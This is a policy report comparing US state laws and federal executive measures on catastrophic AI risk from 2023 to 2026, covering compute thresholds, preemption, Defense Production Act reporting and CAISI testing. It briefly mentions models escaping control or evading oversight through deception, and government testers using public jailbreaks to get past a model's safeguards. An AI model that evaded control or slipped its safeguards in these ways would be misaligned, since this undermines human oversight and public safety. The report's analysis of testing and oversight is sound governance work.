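# States versus Washington as the source of catastrophic AI risk rules in the United States since 2023

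## What counts as a binding rule, and who can make one

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have tried to put legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. These duties concern only incidents that kill or badly injure dozens of people, or destroy about a billion dollars' worth of property. President Joe Biden made the first federal attempt with an executive order in October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked when he returned to office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois then enacted their own laws. Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

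Did the states become the main source of binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in the United States, and if so, was it because Washington had not made any?

People use "AI regulation" to describe statutes with fines, presidential orders, and companies' promises to let government testers see models early. In this report, a duty is binding if somebody can penalise the developer for breaking it or a court can order the developer to comply, so a promise the developer may drop is not binding.

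### Catastrophic risk, frontier models and venue

California's SB 53 (Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

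Under this definition, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, and a crash in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would also fall outside the definition, because no single incident would reach the threshold.

Other American bills set similar thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts them at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's concept of serious risk is broader and includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

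Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and the state laws identify them by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which California defines as companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

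Venue means the level of government that makes and enforces a rule, whether federal, state or foreign. A developer can be subject to rules from several venues at once, as the leading American developers are.

### How the compute threshold works

A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists. Nobody can measure how dangerous the model is that early, though legislators would presumably prefer to regulate on that basis. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions each year, to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

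The estimate is simple arithmetic. A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Its training text comes in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training procedure works out how to correct the parameter. So:

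training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13). Six times 10^12 times 1.7 × 10^13 is 1.02 × 10^26, just over the state line. With 16 trillion tokens the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^25 and fall under it. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those, the fraction in use is the number to multiply.)

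The formula matches official practice in Europe. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe one estimate based on the model's architecture and another based on hardware, which counts chip time. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations and the formula gives 7.52 × 10^22. In another example, which uses the hardware estimate, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 490 trillion per chip per second.

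California counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on refinement has a frontier model. The European threshold for the most heavily regulated models is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The trillion-parameter model above would cross it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

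A fixed compute threshold, though, will cover more models over time. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10^26 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold may also miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings and said that more legislation might then be necessary. European regulators can designate a smaller model individually. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models sets no numerical threshold and leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency.

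### The instruments, from statute to promise

A statute is the strongest and most durable instrument. A legislature passes it, and either the president or governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto. A new president or governor cannot cancel it alone. Undoing it takes another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional, though federal law can also preempt a state statute.

An agency can write binding rules only within the power a statute gives it. Under SB 53, for example, California's Office of Emergency Services may issue a regulation that lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The office must revoke the regulation if that stops being true. A federal agency can usually repeal its own rule only through the same public procedure it used to adopt it, which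 slows a new administration down. Legislatures and courts can also overturn agency rules.

An executive order is quicker to make than a statute, but it is also easier to undo. Valid orders have the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains, but the president's authority must come from the Constitution or from a power that Congress delegated. A later president can revoke an order, and Congress can nullify one that rests on delegated power, according to the service's *Executive Orders*. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule that federal contractors' employees be told they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush ordered it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than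 fifteen months.

Officials can also issue an order to one company, using powers that a statute already gives them. On 12 June 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. Such an order can be more severe and take effect faster than any of the state laws, but it ranks low here because it binds only the company it names, and the officials who issued it can lift it without a legislature's approval.

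Voluntary agreements are the least binding. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements need only the parties' consent and last only as long as both sides consent. A statute can make a company's promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise the company for failing to follow it.

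### Five tests for a rule

Labels are a poor guide to how much these measures require, so each measure in the following chapters is better judged by five questions.

1. Is there a sanction? SB 53 has a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A testing agreement has none unless its terms create one.
2. Who is covered? A rule may reach every developer above a compute line, only those with large revenues, or a single company.
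3. What must the developer do? Publishing a document is a much lighter duty than preventing a harm or holding back a release.
4. Who enforces it? In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so its deterrent effect depends on one office's staff and priorities.
5. How easily can someone withdraw it? A company can walk away from a promise, and a president can revoke an order in an afternoon. Repealing a statute takes a majority in a legislature.

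CSIS compared nine frameworks, six of them state bills and the others European, international or written by a company, and found that all nine included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The duties in SB 53 therefore look a lot like the promises that leading AI companies signed in May 2024 as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The large differences are in sanction, enforcement and withdrawal. These differences matter for any claim that one venue "leads", because a government can write an impressive list of duties that nobody is able to enforce.

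### Why a state can regulate a company based elsewhere

American states have the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government lacks this general authority and must base each law on a power granted by the Constitution. A state therefore does not need Washington's permission to pass laws about dangerous products, including software.

A state can regulate the business that outside companies do there. According to Crowell & Moring, the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice includes every major developer in the world. A company could not avoid SB 53 by moving its head office from San Francisco to Texas. The Constitution limits how far a state may burden commerce between states, but Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told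 Vermont legislators that these laws probably survive because they do not seem to discriminate on purpose against outside firms.

The larger threat to a state law is preemption, its displacement by federal law. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the override. Courts may infer it when federal regulation fills a whole field, as in nuclear safety, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

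The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' police powers unless it makes that purpose clear. But Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and several federal appeals courts no longer use it when a statute has an express preemption clause. The wording of such a clause can determine which state laws survive.

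An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that only an act of Congress, or a court's finding that a state law conflicts with valid federal law that Congress authorised, can displace state law. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws therefore did not cancel any of them, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes. It told federal agencies to look for ways to challenge them. California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and it preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

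Federal preemption can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones.

Incident reporting deadlines show the difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois generally gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a ten-day limit as a floor, developers in California would have to report sooner than they do now, and Illinois could keep its deadline. If the limit were a ceiling, Illinois would lose its 72-hour rule, and its authorities could receive reports a week later. A ban on state AI laws with no federal duties attached would also be a ceiling, and it would remove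 both states' deadlines without replacing them.

Preemption can also be temporary. A June 2026 draft by two House members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The main events, 2023 to 2026

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* records that Governor Gavin Newsom pointed to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed SB 53. Biden's executive order was gone by then. But California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, while the order was still in force, so federal inaction cannot fully explain that first attempt.

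Most of the entries below follow CSIS's account. The last entry comes from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| Date | Event | Venue | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal | Executive order |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Seoul commitments | International | Voluntary agreement |
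| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | California | Failed statute |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Federal | Executive order |
| July 2025 | Congress drops a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Federal | Failed statute |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply | European Union | Statute |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | California | Statute |
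| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Federal | Executive order |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act | New York | Statute |
| June 2026 | Trump order invites developers to share models before release | Federal | Executive order, voluntary for companies |
| 12 June 2026 | Directive restricts access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Federal | Order to one company |
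| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 | Illinois | Statute |
| 23 July 2026 | House members propose the FRONTIER Act, a national framework | Federal | Proposed statute |

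## Reporting by executive order: the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also reached private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The first demands went out in January 2024, so developers faced a federal reporting duty, backed by criminal penalties, twenty months before California enacted SB 53.

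### What developers had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) lists three subjects that a company had to report on. It had to describe any training it was doing or planning, including how it protected the training process against intruders. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough for a thief to run the model) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and what it had done in response.

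The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to get or use, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, beginning when they were "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, so officials would hear about a training run before it started. The reports went to the government, not the public.

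### Which models and computing clusters counted

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

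The order also set numerical thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that state legislators later borrowed, as CSIS notes. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. By the formula for training compute, a model with 10 billion parameters would cross this lower threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The order does not explain the difference, but presumably its drafters thought that a specialised biology model could be dangerous with much less training compute than a chatbot.

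The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models. It defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer, because chips rarely work at their theoretical maximum. Officials could also check developers' reports against the cluster reports, since a company that didn't report a training run would still have needed somewhere to run it.

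The same section required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. That part rested on a different legal basis, the president's emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, as the White House told Congress.

### How a Korean War law could carry the duty

Biden had no AI statute to work from, so he used the Defense Production Act, which Harry Truman signed in 1950 to direct industry towards the needs of the Korean War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, describes the Act's main parts. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a factory's other orders. Title III provides loans and subsidies for extra production. Title VII contains miscellaneous powers, including section 705, which was the basis for the reporting duty.

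Section 705 appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information from any person, require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when he finds this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence making clear that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no government agency already has adequate data.

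Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these industrial surveys as well as export controls, can also take the milder step of subpoenaing a company that does not reply. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order an answer, and defying that order is contempt. Under the Bureau's regulation, a private non-disclosure agreement is no excuse for not answering, and a reply that gives totals where the survey asked for specifics counts as no reply.

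All these powers concern information. Section 705 does not authorize the president to set a safety standard, license a model or stop a release. A developer could have reported that its model gave working help with a biological weapon, released it the next day and still complied in full. The Act's other powers exist to get goods made and delivered, so Biden would have needed another statute to go beyond reporting.

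### The first survey and the proposed quarterly rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan on 26 January 2024 at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The same day, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. By 29 January the White House had listed the measure among its completed actions in a fact sheet, which Norman-Diamond (2024) quoted for Fox News.

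The order called for continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so in September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. A Chinese laboratory training its models in China would not have had to report.

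The procedure had several steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months. The deadlines fell on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October.
2. The Bureau would send back detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
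4. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this every quarter, for seven quarters, before it could stop.

A company that did one very large training run would thus have stayed in touch with the Bureau for nearly two years afterwards.

The questions would have covered the order's three subjects and a fourth, which was any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The Bureau's notice attributed the fourth to the order, although the order lists only three. The Bureau also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some sites, and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre, which could have added others. Biological models would have a separate survey.

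The Bureau estimated that the reporting requirement would affect between zero and 15 companies. The number could have been zero because the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The Bureau put the total burden across all respondents at 5,000 hours a year and gave no dollar figure. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The cost would have been negligible for companies that could afford a training run of this size.

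The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the Bureau appears never to have finalised the rule. It would have become section 702.7 of the federal commerce regulations, but part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the continuously updated online edition.

Companies filed reports under the earlier survey. The Commerce Department press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that developers had notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. It does not name the companies or give the number of reports. Few if any models then in use had crossed the compute threshold, so the red-team results probably came from smaller models or from ones still in development.

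Much of this secrecy comes from the Act. Officials may not publish what a company submits in confidence unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. An official who leaks it faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how complete the reports were, or whether anyone in government acted on them.

### Whether the Act stretched that far

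Republicans in Congress attacked the legal basis for the reporting requirement early. At a House hearing, one member asked what handing over test results had "to do with defense production". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, raised the same objection with Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. He argued that the Defense Production Act was for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that AI developers were not part of the defence supply chain.

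Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) reports that Raimondo replied, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles", but added that AI, semiconductors, data centres, satellites and drones were all technology in the modern world. The Foundation, which opposed the reporting duty, answered that the Act is for making up shortages of defence goods. It argued that AI was not in short supply and that the order did nothing to produce more of it.

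Mehra makes a more careful version of the objection. She accepts that the wording of section 705 could plausibly support the reporting duty, but argues that the information must serve the purposes of the Act, which Congress tied to a defined idea of national defence. Past presidents used the Act for physical goods needed for a crisis or a foreseeable defence need, such as minerals, an oil pipeline, ventilators and vaccines. Biden's order dealt with harms that had not yet happened, and in her view it collected information mainly to prepare for future regulation.

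Mehra relies partly on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute it was based on. She also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a statute as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless it does so clearly.

The Bureau's proposed rule gives the government's fullest explanation for seeking these reports. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether defence manufacturers could get them. It needed test results because an unreliable model inside a military product could injure or kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate the model. It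 also needed to know about dangerous capabilities, in case foreign adversaries or terrorists used them against the United States.

Most of this is ordinary material for a survey of a defence industry, but the part about dangerous capabilities is harder to fit in. Whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen concerns a threat to the country, and only indirectly what its industry can supply. The Bureau argued that the answers would show whether the defence industry needed investment in countermeasures. The Act's definition of national defence also helps the government's case, since it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

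The government had the stronger argument on its power to require information. Section 705 does not require a shortage, and the sentence Congress added in 2003 expressly allows studies of industrial capability. Some of Mehra's criticism concerns bias, content labelling and lost jobs, which the order as a whole addresses but which are not among the subjects on which section 4.2 required reports. The major questions argument also looks weak given a burden of 5,000 hours a year, although Mehra adds that compliance might delay products.

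The objection is stronger against a reporting system with no end date. Industry studies usually end, but companies would have had to keep filing these reports for as long as they trained large models, which looks more like supervision. According to the Foundation, Raimondo also suggested that her department was using the Act because Congress had given it no newer tools. If so, the department was using an old defence statute as a substitute for an AI law that Congress had not passed.

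The courts had not settled the matter by January 2025, when Mehra wrote about what they might do. She argued that Trump could still lawfully require developers to disclose security vulnerabilities if he tied the demand to specific foreign threats.

### The revocation of 20 January 2025

Trump did not take up that suggestion. On his first day back in office he signed *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 was fifty-ninth on the list. The opening paragraphs criticise diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but give no reason for revoking the AI order.

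The instruction to collect continuing reports and the accompanying thresholds lapsed immediately, and the proposed rule lost its main justification. The rule would have been harder to undo if the Bureau had finalised it in the three months between the end of the comment period and the inauguration.

The revocation left the underlying powers in place. It did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegates the act's survey power to the Commerce Department, and it expressly preserved whatever authority agencies hold by law. The Bureau's general survey regulation was still in force in July 2026. The department could therefore have sent AI developers another compulsory survey the day after the revocation, with the same penalties for refusing. Reports that companies had already filed kept their legal protection because it comes from the statute. The cyber emergency behind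 the cloud provisions also continued, as Trump told Congress in March 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

These powers depend on Congress, which has to renew the Defense Production Act periodically. Congress let the Act lapse in September 1990 and had not renewed it when the Gulf War began. The power to demand information is a little more secure than the rest, because section 705 stays in force for two years after the Act expires.

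The revoking order also directed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. That review would have included the 2024 survey. When Trump addressed frontier models in June 2026, he chose a voluntary arrangement without licensing or compulsory clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

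### How the duty does on the five tests

The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, and California's maximum under SB 53 is a hundred times higher. The possibility of a criminal conviction or a contempt order probably mattered more, because it could apply to individuals as well as companies.

The order covered very few companies in practice, although it had no revenue threshold, so a small, well-funded start-up above the compute line would have had the same duties as Google. Those duties were modest, since a company could satisfy the government by describing a danger without reducing it. The Bureau could issue subpoenas to enforce them, and the Justice Department would have had to bring any court case. Because the reports were confidential, journalists and researchers could not point out a missing or misleading one, so the system relied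 on officials to notice.

The reporting duty's greatest weakness was how easily it could be withdrawn. It ended six days short of a year after the first survey went out, and ending it required no legislative vote or agency consultation.

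## Voluntary promises and federal testing agreements

Biden's order compelled companies to hand over information, but most of what AI developers have given Washington since 2023 has been voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, bring in outside experts, guard model weights against theft and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made promises similar to the later requirements of SB 53. Each would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. However, the companies chose their own thresholds, and no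 government could penalise them for crossing one.

### The AI Safety Institute's first agreements

Neither set of promises gave government testers access to a model. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into measuring models' capabilities and making them safer. It could share its findings with a company and suggest changes, but it could not delay a release because no statute gave it that power and the companies had not agreed to it.

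In the autumn of 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined whether the model could help with biological work open to misuse, whether it could hack, how well it wrote software and did AI research, and how well its safeguards held up. They also tested its predecessor and some OpenAI models for comparison. The upgraded model solved about a third of 40 public hacking challenges, roughly as many as the best of the other models.

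The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse), and in most cases they got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October and the two institutes published their results in November, so people could use the model for about a month before they could read about the weakness.

### From safety institute to CAISI

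In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented the change as a break with regulation, and also tasked the centre with assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies. The centre remained inside NIST and kept testing models, and the Commerce Department described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president, Brad Carson, said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, but that lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

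The testing agreements continued after the institute was renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month counting from August 2024, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

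Developers often supply these models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A publicly available model will usually refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a tester who asks it learns how reliable the refusals are, but not what the model could explain without them. Refusals can fail, as the 2024 test showed, and someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. Testing a version without safeguards gives a better idea of the worst case. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

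The testing agreements give officials much deeper access than Biden's reporting duty, which gave them a company's own account of its tests but no access to the model. But a company can leave a testing agreement whenever it likes, whereas it could be prosecuted for ignoring the survey used to enforce the reporting duty. NIST says the agreements are meant to support "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement gives no example of a company that changed or held back a model because of what the testers found.

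### Mythos and the turn in federal policy

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing rules on AI. It changed course in 2026 after AI models became much better at hacking. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave access only to a small group of critical infrastructure companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these companies reportedly used the model to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, which allowed the flaws to be fixed before anyone published them. MeriTalk reported that by early May Anthropic had confirmed it was discussing the model with US officials.

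Davis Wright Tremaine cites two causes for alarm besides Mythos. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI than a year earlier, and Google had just identified its first case of an attacker exploiting an unpublished flaw with a technique that AI had developed.

Early access to a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos is useful to officials for reasons that have little to do with regulation. Whoever gets it first can repair their own systems or break into someone else's, and the federal government has many systems to repair. This probably explains why an administration that disliked AI regulation asked for models before their release. The resulting order does not mention Mythos, so the link is inferred from timing and resemblance. One of its provisions set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and patch software flaws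 together, which Davis Wright Tremaine compares to Project Glasswing.

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30, but little else changed. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the argument, since Trump then signed practically the same document.

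### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things.

They had to create a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

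They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers, under which a company could ask whether a model it was developing would be covered. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need such help. The 30 days are counted back from the release to the partners, so the government could have the model considerably more than a month before the public. If a company planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in November, officials could have it from 1 September.

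Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A company that declined to take part would face no penalty under the order. If officials mishandled a participating company's model, the company would have to sue under another law or a contract, because the order's closing provisions create no enforceable rights against the government.

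The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's order and the state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The NSA's threshold can therefore cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a large one that doesn't, and nobody has to keep raising it as computing gets cheaper. But officials can't test a model until at least part of it exists, so they lose the advance notice that a compute threshold gives. The law firm Ropes & Gray also points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, because the criteria are secret.

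The threshold also considers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks, so the government might still test such a model, but under a different arrangement and without the 30-day window.

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet issued with the order, contrasted Trump's partnership with industry to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Trump asked for more than Biden had in one respect, a month of access to the model itself, but his officials could not require it.

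Critics objected less to the scheme being voluntary than to how it concentrates judgement in one agency. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. She also objects that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. That choice could be worth a lot of money, since it determines which bank or utility gets the best defensive tools first. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for income, assess the benchmarks, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The NSA would still make the final decision. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published hacking benchmark would give attackers ideas and developers a target to train for, but there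 is a much weaker case for keeping the partner criteria secret.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The deadline was 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the White House also kept the unclassified framework private and had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

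People who attended a closed White House meeting on 4 August with representatives of more than ten companies have disclosed some details of the federal testing framework. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collects several of these accounts. Trump's advisers told the companies that for now the government would not ask to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been finished. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work together, with no single official in charge.

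Leaving out open-weight models is a large gap. A company can switch off a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but it can do neither once it has published a model's weights, so testing before release matters most for open models. Companies that favour open models, including Meta and Nvidia, argue that openness improves security because more people can use the models for defence. That may be true of open models in general, but it doesn't justify releasing one without testing it.

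Because the text is secret, it is also hard to say how voluntary the framework is. A few days before the deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed this among the open questions, along with the review process and the definition of a frontier model. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in a letter what standards it used to evaluate models, and said that companies and the public needed clear rules instead of shifting instructions. Developers that attended the meeting can at least read what the government expects of them, but their smaller competitors cannot, and neither can state legislators who might want to write a compatible law.

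### The testing centre in November 2026

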